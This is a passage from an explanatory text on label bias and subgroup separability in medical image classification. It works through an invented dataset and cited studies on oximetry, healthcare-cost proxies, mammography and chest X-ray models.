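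A hospital's model can use race as a shortcut when it combines an oximeter reading with something that reveals race, such as a field in the patient's record. The reading alone isn't enough, because it is a single number without separate sensitive features. With both, the model can learn that a reading of 95% is less reassuring in a Black patient. This adjustment helps as long as the hospital keeps the same oximeters, because a model without it would miss more of the Black patients who need oxygen. If the hospital bought oximeters that worked equally well on all skin, the same adjustment would make the model overestimate Black patients' risk.

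The rule of imagining an unbiased deployment setting gives no clear answer here, because pigment will always affect light, but the resulting error depends on how manufacturers design and calibrate their devices. Measuring skin tone directly would at least avoid using race as a rough substitute for it.

*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* covered 87,971 patients in five databases and found that hidden hypoxaemia was associated with higher mortality and later organ dysfunction. This association does not establish how many deaths more accurate readings would have prevented.

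An oximeter's errors can also affect the diagnosis. Sleep clinics often use drops in blood oxygen to decide how severe a patient's sleep apnea is. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a Mass General Brigham study in which oxygen-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow for Black participants than for white participants. If a dataset used those severity scores as labels, the error would affect $Y$ as well as $X_Z$, and two people with the same breathing problem could receive different labels.

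## Annotation disparities

Labels based on faulty oximeter readings are one example of an annotation disparity, in which $P(Y \mid Z, A)$ differs between groups. The path from the sensitive features to the label is

$$X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow Y$$

Because this path bypasses both the disease and its features, conditioning on them leaves it open.

Outside medical imaging, researchers usually call annotation disparities "label bias". *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) defines it as a causal link between a protected attribute and the label that the ground truth does not warrant. Such a link can come from a doctor's prejudice, a faulty device, or a decision to record something easier to measure than the disease.

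### Unrecorded illness in one group

In the original form of the invented dataset, 20% of each group is ill and the feature is equally informative in both. An annotation disparity arises if doctors record every illness in group 0 but label half of the ill people in group 1 as healthy, regardless of the feature.

| | Ill, labelled ill | Ill, labelled healthy | Well | Share labelled ill | Share truly ill |
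|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, with feature | 160 | 0 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Group 1, with feature | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Group 0, without feature | 40 | 0 | 720 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Group 1, without feature | 20 | 20 | 720 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

A model trained on these labels predicts a 33% chance of illness for members of group 1 who have the feature, when the true figure is 67%. Neither more data of the same kind nor clearer images would change this. Even if the feature appeared in every ill person and no healthy one, the model would predict a 100% chance of illness for people with the feature in group 0 and 50% for those in group 1.

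Let $m_a$ be the share of ill people in group $a$ whom doctors label as healthy, and $f_a$ the share of healthy people whom they label as ill. If these rates do not depend on anything else about the person, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid x, a) = f_a + (1 - m_a - f_a)\,P(Z=1 \mid x, a)$$

*How to be fair?* (2024) states the general result that the biased and true probabilities are linearly related when the chance of a changed label depends only on the true label and the group. In group 1, $m_a$ is 0.5 and $f_a$ is 0, so every probability is halved. As long as $m_a + f_a$ is below 1, the model still ranks the members of a group in the right order. The harm comes from comparing people across groups or applying one cut-off to everyone. But if doctors tend to overlook one form of the disease in a group, the ranking within that group can also be wrong.

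### Test sets with the same errors

Developers usually take their test set from the same records as their training set, so it contains the same mistakes. A common fairness check is for sufficiency, which means that people with the same score are equally likely to be ill in every group. The table applies this check to people with the feature, for a model that uses the group and a blind model that cannot tell the groups apart.

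| | Score | Share labelled ill | Share truly ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the group, group 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Model that uses the group, group 1 | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Blind model, group 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Blind model, group 1 | 50% | 33% | 67% |

People who get a score of 50% from the group-blind model are equally likely to be ill in both groups, but their true risk is higher than 50%. The model that uses the group underestimates the risk only in group 1. When evaluated against the recorded labels, however, the model that uses the group looks perfectly calibrated and the group-blind model looks unfair.

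Accuracy is just as misleading. Suppose a clinic refers everyone with a score above 40%. If it uses the model that relies on the group, it refers nobody in group 1 and misses all 200 ill people. If it uses the blind model, it finds 160 of them. Measured against the recorded labels, the model that uses the group is right for 90% of group 1 and the blind model for 82%. Measured against who is actually ill, the figures are 80% and 88%. A developer who compared the models' test accuracy on the recorded labels would therefore choose the worse model.

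*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many fairness metrics, including calibration and equal false-positive rates, depend on the test labels being correct. Papers on these metrics often acknowledge that labels might be biased, but rarely measure the bias. Measuring it requires more accurate labels for at least a sample of people. Employers' decisions are easier to check for bias than diagnoses, because researchers can send out job applications that differ only in the applicant's age or name and compare the replies.

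### Report language and age

Jones and colleagues illustrate an unfair annotation disparity with chest X-rays that a language model has labelled by reading the radiologists' reports. If the language model learned from more English than Spanish text, it may make more mistakes on Spanish reports. Where the language of the reports depends on the location, and scanners leave recognisable marks on the images, the path is

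$$X_A \leftarrow \text{location} \rightarrow \text{report language} \rightarrow Y$$

An image classifier trained on these labels can use the scanner marks to predict which X-rays the language model tends to mislabel. Patients in the Spanish-speaking location then receive worse diagnoses, although their disease is the same as other patients' and looks the same on X-rays.

This case is hypothetical, but a 2026 review by Mehda, Oishi and colleagues, *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, makes it more plausible. It describes how models trained mainly on English can represent Spanish reports very differently from English reports with the same clinical meaning. That is weaker evidence than a difference in error rates, since software could represent two reports differently and still extract the right diagnosis from both.

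The review also covers models that learn directly from pairs of images and reports, where the text replaces the label. Developers often use a language model to shorten clinical notes that are too long. According to Mehda and colleagues, the poorly summarised records disproportionately belong to minority patients, and training may then treat patients with similar diseases as unrelated cases. They also report that variation in labels correlates with annotators' demographics, and they list no mitigation method specifically for labelling disparities.

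*No Fair Lunch* uses the diagnosis of osteoporosis, a loss of bone density, from CT scans as its fair example. The frequency of osteoporosis and similar diseases varies with age, so doctors may give different diagnoses to an old and a young patient whose scans look the same. A model trained on these diagnoses will probably learn to use signs of age. Jones and colleagues think this may be desirable if the hospitals that use the model apply the same diagnostic criteria.

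Even doctors who use age sensibly will miss more osteoporosis in younger patients and overdiagnose it in older ones, and the model will reproduce both errors. If later tests confirmed every diagnosis, the labels would still be related to age, but through a prevalence disparity. Jones and colleagues mention bone density as a feature from which a model might infer age, but low bone density is also the main sign of the disease, so it belongs to $X_Z$ as well as $X_A$.

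### Health costs and recorded crime

A proxy label is a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to observe. Even if it is recorded accurately, it creates an annotation disparity when its relation to the real target differs between groups.

The best-known case is a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for high-risk care management, which offers extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and linked them to the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

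A program that selected patients for extra help did so by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. At the 97th percentile of the program's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

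Comparing average labels would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients, at \$8,442 a year against \$7,540. But they also had more active illnesses, 1.90 on average against 1.20, so their cost per illness was about \$4,400, against \$6,300 for White patients. This comparison is crude because illnesses differ in severity. The count of illnesses may also be too low for people with poor access to care, because it depends on diagnoses. If so, the true gap in health at a given score was larger than the measured one.

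A diagnosis can be a proxy for disease. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) considers a model of diabetes risk trained on whether survey respondents reported a diagnosis. If the difference between diagnosis and disease correlates with a predictor, the model's errors can too, and the model may underestimate the risk of people who already receive too little care.

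Criminal justice has a similar problem, because courts and police know only about recorded crime. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) presents a causal graph in which $Z$ is whether a person commits another crime and $Y$ is whether someone reports and prosecutes it. Race affects whether crime is recorded, for example through police bias, but is assumed not to affect whether people commit it. Race also affects the predictors, including past convictions, which depend on earlier policing.

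Anthis and Veitch prove that in this graph, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it makes positive predictions equally often for each race (demographic parity). The result depends on the assumption about race and crime, which cannot be tested with data on recorded crime. Parity does not guarantee accuracy. The blind model in the invented dataset satisfies parity because the feature is equally common in both groups, but its estimate of 50% is too low for everyone with the feature. Anthis and Veitch acknowledge that when labels are faulty, a fair predictor's accuracy depends on how the errors arose.

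### Judging fairness with a proxy

In the Obermeyer case, researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with a second measure of health. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) shows when such a comparison is informative. It builds on the causal framework for proxy labels in *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) and focuses on errors that depend on the group.

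Their test depends on whether the proxy $Y$ comes after the true outcome $Z$ or before it. A proxy that comes after the outcome, as a diagnosis or a medical bill comes after the disease, is unbiased in the graph if $Y \perp A \mid Z$, which rules out an annotation disparity. For a proxy that comes before the outcome and affects it, as blood pressure affects the risk of a stroke, the condition is $Z \perp A \mid Y$. Blood pressure would be a biased proxy if people with the same blood pressure had different risks of stroke depending on their group $A$.

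For a proxy that comes after the outcome, Mhasawade and colleagues reach the following conclusions about sufficiency:

- If the proxy is unbiased and a model fails the check on it, the model also fails on the true outcome.
- If the proxy is unbiased and the model passes, the model is fair on the true outcome only under further assumptions, because a noisy proxy can hide a real disparity.
- If the proxy is biased and the model passes, the model fails on the true outcome, provided that no effects happen to cancel.
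- If the proxy is biased and the model fails, its fairness on the true outcome remains unknown.

Simulations confirmed the general pattern. A model trained on a biased proxy passed the check on that proxy but failed it on the true outcome and on two unbiased proxies. The failure was easier to see on the less noisy unbiased proxy.

They then used a synthetic version of the hospital data, released by Obermeyer's team and covering 48,784 patient-years. They trained a linear model to predict medical spending without using race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, White patients had higher costs than Black patients, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who looked only at costs might conclude that the model overestimated Black patients' needs, and add race as an input to correct this.

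When Mhasawade and colleagues did this, costs at that percentile became equal, but the gap in chronic conditions widened. The new model had learned that Black patients cost less than expected from their records and lowered their scores, so those who still reached a given score were sicker. This is the shortcut $X_A \leftarrow A \rightarrow Y$, with race itself as the sensitive feature. Giving the model the attribute suits a fair prevalence disparity, but it can do harm when the label is biased.

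The analysis treats the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy for health, but poor access to care may bias that number. Mhasawade and colleagues note that their approach needs at least one unbiased proxy and enough knowledge of the subject to draw the graph. How to recognise a biased proxy without these is an open question.

A small sample may be enough to choose between candidate labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a measure called AEquity to 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, with the two racial groups balanced, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels. It reports that a sample of this size can identify the label with the least systematic distortion. The method can only choose among the labels it is given, so it would not help if all of them were biased.

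### Relabelling and error models

Jones and colleagues see two ways to correct an unfair annotation disparity: relabel the data under a consistent policy, or make strong assumptions about how the errors arose.

Relabelling works even if the new labels contain mistakes, as long as the mistakes are equally common in every group. The new annotators must be able to see what the old ones missed. If a disease is invisible on the scan, a second reader will not find it, and only a biopsy or follow-up can supply the label. Relabelling a large dataset is expensive, but relabelling a smaller test set would at least show how large the disparity is.

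With a relabelled sample, a developer could also estimate the error rates $m_a$ and $f_a$ and reverse the linear formula. In group 1, dividing 33% by 0.5 gives the correct 67%. The correction assumes that doctors miss the same share of illnesses whatever the image looks like. If doctors instead missed all 40 ill people without the feature and 60 of the 160 with it, they would still miss half of the group's illnesses, but the same correction would give estimates of 83% with the feature and 0% without it, when the true figures are 67% and 5%.

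In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) make two assumptions so that they don't need any correct labels. The first is that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion, such as demographic parity. The second is that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as any labels that violate the criterion by the same amount could be, which might be the case if annotators tried to be accurate but were biased. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another.

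For demographic parity, these assumptions imply that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Correcting it means multiplying by some constant $k_a$:

$$\frac{P(Z=1 \mid x,a)}{P(Z=0 \mid x,a)} = k_a \times \frac{P(Y=1 \mid x,a)}{P(Y=0 \mid x,a)}$$

The method finds the constant by trial and error. It trains a classifier and compares the groups' rates of positive predictions. If one group's rate is too low, the method gives more weight to that group's positive examples and less to its negative ones, then trains again. It does not change the labels, which Jiang and Nachum consider an advantage because the law may treat training on altered labels as training on falsified data.

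In group 1 of the invented dataset, the correction would raise the estimated risk from 33% to about 60% for people with the feature, and from 3% to 7% for people without it. This is a large improvement, but the true figures are 67% and 5%. The correction misses them because doctors who miss half of all illnesses halve the probabilities rather than dividing the odds by a constant.

A false assumption about fairness is more harmful. If only 10% of group 1 were actually ill and every label were correct, a member of that group with the feature would have a 47% chance of being ill. The method would still raise the group's positive rate to 20%, which would raise the estimated chance for that member to about 77%. Which situation applies cannot be determined from the recorded labels.

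Jiang and Nachum tested their method on handwritten digits after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". Ordinary training on these labels reached 88.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, compared with 96.2% for their method and 97.9% for training on the true labels. Their method required specifying that 10% of the digits should be 2s. For a disease, the corresponding figure would have to come from outside the dataset. On a dataset of US incomes, the method almost eliminated differences in positive predictions between groups, but the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. This error rate was measured against the recorded labels, so if those labels are biased, as the method assumes, the increase does not show that the predictions became worse.

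Later work has tried to find biased labels by looking for those that a model confidently contradicts. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to outlines of objects such as skin lesions. It cites evidence that annotators draw outlines too tightly or too loosely when contrast is low, as it can be on some skin tones. To audit a dataset, the researchers train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the label of each pixel in the rest, and mark the pixels where it confidently disagrees with the annotator. They then compare how often this happens in each group, and whether the outlines tend to be too large or too small.

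Such an audit can fail if the model has learned the bias. Suppose the feature appears in every ill person and no healthy one, and doctors again miss half the illnesses in group 1. A model blind to group gives everyone with the feature a 75% chance of a positive label. The audit counts a prediction as confident if it reaches the average predicted probability among people with that label. That average is also 75%, so the audit correctly marks all 100 missed illnesses. A model that recognises the group gives people in group 1 with the feature a 50% chance. The threshold rises to 83%, so the audit marks none of the missed illnesses. Parikh and colleagues warn that their estimates may reflect systematic errors in the model as well as in the labels.

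To correct the outlines, they train a model to represent each group's annotation style, then have it draw every outline in the style of a reference group. They also ignore the edges of the other group's outlines during training. This assumes that the reference group has the better annotations. If developers choose the wrong group, the model will apply the worse style to everyone.

Parikh and colleagues also tested an automatic rule that selects the group with the lowest average loss early in training, but they caution that a group's loss may be low only because its images are easier. Underdiagnosis can also lower a group's loss. In the invented dataset, group 1 has half as many positive labels as group 0, which makes its labels easier to predict, so the rule would select the group with the wrong labels.

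## When a model can use the shortcut

In the example of an annotation disparity, doctors missed half of the illnesses in group 1. A model that recognised the groups underestimated the risk only in group 1, while a model blind to the groups underestimated it for everyone. Most real images fall between these two cases, because they give some information about the person's group but not enough to determine it. *Subgroup separability* is how well a classifier can predict a person's group from the input. It depends mainly on the strength of the arrow from $A$ to $X_A$.

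### Splitting a prediction by group

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, derived the effect of separability from the law of total probability. Everyone with a given image $x$ belongs to some group $a$, so the probability of a label $y$ is a sum over the groups:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(y, a \mid x) = \sum_a P(y \mid x, a)\,P(a \mid x)$$

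Here $P(y \mid x, a)$ is the probability of label $y$ for a member of group $a$ with image $x$, and $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a person with image $x$ belongs to group $a$. Ordinary training makes a model approximate the whole sum.

If the image makes one group $a'$ almost certain, $P(a' \mid x)$ is close to 1 and the other terms nearly vanish. This leaves $P(y \mid x, a')$, so the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image contains no information about the group, $P(a \mid x)$ equals $P(a)$, the group's share of the data, and the model applies the same weighted average of the groups' rules to everyone. Jones and Glocker state this general form, whereas the 2023 paper gave every group equal weight, which is correct only for groups of equal size.

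The table applies the formula to people with the feature in the annotation example. Their true risk is 67% in both groups, but the risk calculated from the labels is 67% in group 0 and 33% in group 1.

| What the image reveals | Group 1's share of the data | Estimate for group 0 | Estimate for group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the group, with certainty | any | 67% | 33% |
| nothing about the group | 10% | 63% | 63% |
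| nothing about the group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| nothing about the group | 90% | 37% | 37% |

With equal groups, the average estimate is 50% whether or not the image reveals the group. Separability therefore affects how the shortfall is distributed between the groups, but not its total. If the image does not reveal the group, the model's estimate is lower for everyone who has the feature, not only for the group whose illnesses the doctors missed.

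Whether this matters to patients depends on the size of the mislabelled group. Suppose the image does not reveal the group, and a clinic refers everyone with an estimated risk above 40%. If group 1 makes up 10% of the data, the correct labels of group 0 outweigh the errors, and the clinic refers everyone with the feature. If group 1 makes up 90%, the clinic refers nobody, and ill people in group 0 go undetected although their labels were correct. A comparison between groups would show no disparity in either case. Jones and colleagues therefore warn that fairness measures based on such comparisons can miss label bias when separability is low.

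Images can also give partial information about a person's group. If the groups are equal in size and the sensitive features indicate the right group 80% of the time, the model estimates 60% for people who look like members of group 0 and 40% for those who look like members of group 1.

### Eleven measurements and an experiment with false labels

To measure separability, Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the group and calculated their AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC. Here, AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. It differs from accuracy, the share of correct answers. If the groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to about 82% accuracy, and 0.64 to about 60%.

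They used five public datasets, some of which record more than one attribute, giving eleven dataset-attribute combinations. PAPILA contains fundus images (photographs of the back of the eye), HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k contain skin images, and CheXpert and MIMIC contain chest X-rays.

| Dataset and attribute | AUROC for predicting the group | Images with a false label in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
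| PAPILA, sex | 0.64 | 3.1% |
| HAM10000, sex | 0.72 | 1.3% |
| HAM10000, age | 0.80 | 1.9% |
| PAPILA, age | 0.81 | 4.5% |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin tone | 0.89 | 0.8% |
| CheXpert, age | 0.92 | 14.3% |
| MIMIC, age | 0.93 | 12.2% |
| CheXpert, race | 0.94 | 5.0% |
| MIMIC, race | 0.95 | 3.5% |
| CheXpert, sex | 0.98 | 9.4% |
| MIMIC, sex | 0.99 | 7.8% |

The same attribute can be easy to recognise in one kind of image and hard in another. Sex is very easy to recognise on a chest X-ray, but the classifiers often got it wrong from a photograph of the retina.

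The researchers then created an annotation disparity in each dataset by relabelling a random 25% of the ill people in one group as "healthy". For each combination, they trained ten diagnostic models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on the original labels. Accuracy fell significantly only where the AUROC for predicting the group was above 0.9. The drop was mainly in the mislabelled group, and was larger where the groups were easier to tell apart. Accuracy for the other group mostly did not fall, except that it fell somewhat for men in MIMIC when the false labels were among women. Jones and colleagues think these models learned separate rules for men and women, which left fewer examples for each rule.

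The formula predicts that low separability spreads the error over everyone, but neither group had a significant loss when separability was below 0.9. The researchers explain that the false labels were a small part of the whole dataset, so the correct labels outweighed them, as in the 10% row of the first table.

These results do not establish 0.9 as a general threshold, however, because the datasets differed in more than separability. Every combination above 0.9 comes from the two chest X-ray datasets, where 58% to 94% of each group counts as ill, compared with 6% to 30% in the other datasets. Mislabelling a quarter of the ill therefore falsified more labels in most of the X-ray experiments, as the last column of the table shows (calculated from the published group sizes and disease rates). Missed illnesses also reduce accuracy less where few people are ill. The X-ray test sets contained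 roughly 38,000 and 55,000 images and PAPILA's only 84, so a real loss in PAPILA could easily have gone undetected.

Jones and colleagues also varied the share of false labels and found that the order of the datasets stayed mostly the same. The order is therefore not peculiar to the 25% level, but other differences between the datasets could still explain it. A cleaner test would vary separability within a single dataset.

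### Scanner groups and random groups

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, ran such a test on 192,090 mammograms, using models that had to distinguish dense from less dense breast tissue. In one version, they grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a classifier could recognise perfectly (AUROC 1.00). In the other, they assigned the images at random to three equal groups, which a classifier could recognise no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

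Radiologists grade density from A to D, and the models had to separate A and B from C and D. In one group at a time, the researchers relabelled the images of 30% of the patients with grade C as less dense. They chose grade C because annotators are more likely to confuse it with B than to mistake the densest tissue for fatty tissue.

Stanley and colleagues set the cut-off for calling an image dense so that the false-positive rate on a separate validation set was 10%. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels that contained the same bias as the training data. The table gives the true-positive rate for the mislabelled group, which is the share of that group's dense images that the model detected.

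| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No false labels | False training labels, correct validation labels | False labels in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random group | 33% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

When one of three random groups was mislabelled, the false labels lowered the scores of dense images in all three. A cut-off chosen on correct labels compensated for this. With a cut-off chosen on biased labels, the true positive rate fell to 0.83 in every group, including the two with correct labels.

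When the mislabelled images came from Fujifilm scanners, the model gave lower scores mainly to dense Fujifilm images. Correct validation labels hardly helped, because the cut-off has to suit the whole dataset, which Hologic images dominate. Detection fell from 0.92 to 0.75 for Fujifilm but stayed at 0.91 for the other two manufacturers. A separate cut-off for Fujifilm might recover some of the loss, but it would require correct labels for enough Fujifilm images.

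The drop for Hologic, from 0.90 to 0.52, comes from the cut-off. The published counts imply that about 19% of the validation images labelled as less dense were in fact dense. A model that correctly flagged 90% of these would appear to have a false-positive rate of at least 17%. Bringing that apparent rate down to 10% meant raising the cut-off until the model missed about half of the dense Hologic images. For Fujifilm, the share of mislabelled images was below 1%, so biased validation labels made little further difference. A small set of correct labels can therefore prevent much of the harm when the mislabelled group is very large or the model cannot recognise it, but not when the group is small and easy to recognise.

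The Hologic experiment also shows a limit of the formula, which describes an ideal model with unlimited data. The internal features of dense images shifted for all three manufacturers, and with the cut-off chosen on correct labels, false positives for GE rose from 17% to 23%. A model that recognised every scanner perfectly could have confined the error to Hologic images. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the false labels were so common that the model applied what it learned from them to the whole dataset. A real network also shares most of its features between groups and may have too few examples of a small group to learn a separate rule for it.

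The study is limited because the researchers assumed that the original density labels were correct, tested only one rate of mislabelling in one direction, and used scanners rather than demographic groups.

### When a group's share of the data matters

Group size also matters when nobody has falsified labels, because a model may perform poorly on people from groups that are rare in its training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied when this happens. They retrained the final layer of models that had already learned a task, using datasets of a fixed size in which one group's share varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

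The effect of including a group in the training data varied widely. A model that detected pleural effusion on MIMIC X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not the retraining data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was trained without any from that source. The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. For example, patients with support devices such as tubes made up less than 20% of the original X-ray training data, but adding more of these patients did not improve the model's predictions for them.

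Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share matters when the model represents the groups differently *given the label*. In the X-ray example, this would mean comparing old and young patients with an effusion, and then old and young patients without one. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

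If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each label, then two final layers $\theta'$ and $\theta''$, trained with different group shares, satisfy

$$|\text{Acc}_{\theta'}(a) - \text{Acc}_{\theta''}(a)| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}_{\theta'} - \text{Acc}_{\theta''}|$$

where $\text{Acc}(a)$ is the accuracy in group $a$ and $\text{Acc}$ the accuracy overall. The reasoning is easiest to follow if accuracy gives both labels equal weight, as it did in their experiments. Any final layer is then at most $\varepsilon$ more or less accurate in one group than overall, because it receives almost the same features from both. Comparing two layers allows this difference twice. If $\varepsilon$ is small and overall accuracy hardly changes, accuracy within the group cannot change much either.

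The experiments suggest that a large distance often makes group shares important, although the theorem does not guarantee it. In one experiment, a network sorted coloured handwritten digits into odd and even. Its features separated digits above 5 from those below 5 about twice as strongly as red digits from green ones. Removing one range of digits from the retraining data sharply reduced accuracy on that range, while removing a colour made almost no difference. The same pattern appeared in X-rays, skin images and online comments, and when the researchers trained whole networks from scratch. When they trained a network to reduce the distance by about 13%, its small sensitivity to group shares disappeared. They call this preliminary evidence that the separation causes the sensitivity and is not just correlated with it.

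This kind of separation differs from the one Jones and colleagues measured. A classifier can predict whether a MIMIC patient is over 60 with an AUROC of 0.93, yet changing older patients' share of the retraining data made no difference to how well the model detected effusions in them. Effusions at different ages apparently look similar enough to the model that the share doesn't matter.

### Label bias makes models encode the group

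How separable the groups are in the images is fixed before training starts, but how strongly a model's internal features encode the group depends on the labels. Jones and colleagues tested this by retraining only the final layer of their diagnostic models to predict the group. Models trained on falsified labels encoded more group information when their images contained more of it, but models trained on the original labels showed no significant association between the two.

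Parikh and colleagues found a similar effect in image segmentation, where the label is an outline. They used 30,000 photographs of faces and shrank the outlines for a growing share of the women, leaving the men's unchanged. The photographs stayed the same, but the distance between the average features of men and women rose from 7.5 with no shrunken outlines to 19.0 when all the women's outlines were shrunk. The AUROC of a simple classifier that predicted sex from the features was already 0.98, so it could rise only slightly, to nearly 1.

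The effect was less regular in their other datasets. In images of cells, a classifier could identify one group perfectly from the start because of a colour tint. Most measures of separation fell slightly as the researchers replaced more of that group's outlines with looser ones, and rose above the starting level only when they had replaced all of them. In skin images, the distance between light and dark skin tones grew from 6.4 to 9.6, though another measure dipped at the halfway point.

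In the face experiment, the harm also grew with the share of false labels. Parikh and colleagues scored each predicted outline against the correct one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. The gap between men's and women's scores was 5.5 points when half of the women's outlines had been shrunk, 17.0 when three quarters had, and 21.0 when all had. The gap probably jumps after the halfway point because a segmentation model gives each pixel its more likely label. Once most of the women's outlines are too small, the wrong label is more likely near the edge of a woman's face.

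The same reasoning applies to the 2023 experiment, where a quarter of the ill people in one group had false labels. A model that learned this pattern exactly would multiply the group's risks by 0.75. With a cut-off of 50%, the only additional people it would miss are those whose true risk was between 50% and 67%, so it would still detect the clearest cases.

Someone who had only the biased outlines would have seen the opposite trend, with the gap between men and women falling from 11.4 points to 10.0 as the share of shrunken outlines rose from half to three quarters.

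Parikh and colleagues write that when groups are hard to separate, errors may spread to both and create a large fairness gap. The spread of errors is consistent with the formula and the mammogram results, but the large gap is not. If a model cannot tell the groups apart, false labels in one group should lower performance in both by similar amounts.

### Encoding a group is not the same as using it

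Glocker and colleagues argued in their study of race and chest X-rays that a model's features can reveal the group even if its diagnoses do not depend on it. Suppose a network has two internal features, $u$ and $v$, and its final layer diagnoses disease from $u + v$. If race correlates with $u - v$, a new final layer can predict race from the same two features, even though the diagnosis does not depend on $u - v$. Glocker and colleagues compare checking the features for group information to a medical test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. If the features do not reveal the group, the final layer cannot be using it, but if they do, the final layer may or may not be using it.

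A stronger sign would be that unfairness increases with how strongly a model encodes the sensitive attribute. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures this correlation in models for chest X-rays and skin conditions. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) compares how strongly models encode each attribute with the size of the underdiagnosis gap for that attribute. Comparisons between attributes are harder to interpret because some, such as age, are both easy to recognise and closely related to disease.

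Another approach is to remove the information and see whether the diagnosis gets worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC and six large pretrained networks. They subtracted from each network's features the part that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, then trained a new classifier for each of ten findings and measured how far its AUROC fell.

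| Attribute | AUROC for predicting it from the features | Average fall in AUROC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The networks encoded sex most strongly, but removing that information hardly affected the classifiers. Removing information about heart failure, which was harder to detect, had at least ten times as much effect. Across 24 attributes, how strongly an attribute was associated with the finding in the patients' records explained about half of the variation in the effect of removing it. How strongly the networks encoded the attribute explained very little of the rest.

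We would expect this from the formula. A shortcut needs both an open path in the data and an input that reveals the group. A high $P(a \mid x)$ changes the prediction only if $P(y \mid x, a)$ also differs between groups. If people with the same image have the same chance of the label in every group, the weighted average is the same whatever the weights, so knowing the group does not improve the prediction.

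Unequal performance across groups does not prove that a model uses group membership either. Kim and colleagues found that AUROC differed by an average of 0.069 between the racial groups on which the classifiers did best and worst. In the six networks used for the removal test, removing race reduced the difference only from 0.071 to 0.070. They attribute the difference mainly to how findings and labels are distributed across the groups, and partly to chance variation in the smaller groups.

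Their test removed only linear information. A small neural network could still predict sex from the remaining features with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a more flexible diagnostic model might use information that the linear classifiers could not. They also kept the pretrained networks frozen, whereas developers often continue to train them on the diagnostic task. The experiments with falsified labels suggest that this training could teach a network to rely on the group if group membership helps predict the labels. The effect of a remedy also depends on separability. Jones and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model to discard sensitive information did more harm where the images contained little of it.

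## Whether data can show which mechanism is at work

The right remedy for a shortcut depends on the mechanism behind it, but a developer usually has only the images, the patients' groups and the recorded labels. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues argue that these data cannot show which mechanism is at work. For any training dataset, someone could construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well, and a method or metric that is appropriate under one may be inappropriate under the other. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems of optimisation for the related point that no model can perform perfectly in every possible deployment setting.

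### Two explanations of the same records

The invented dataset is enough to prove the point. In group 0, 20% of members are still ill and every label is still correct. The table gives two accounts of the 1,000 people in group 1.

| Group 1 | Doctors miss half of the illnesses | All labels are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Ill people with the feature | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
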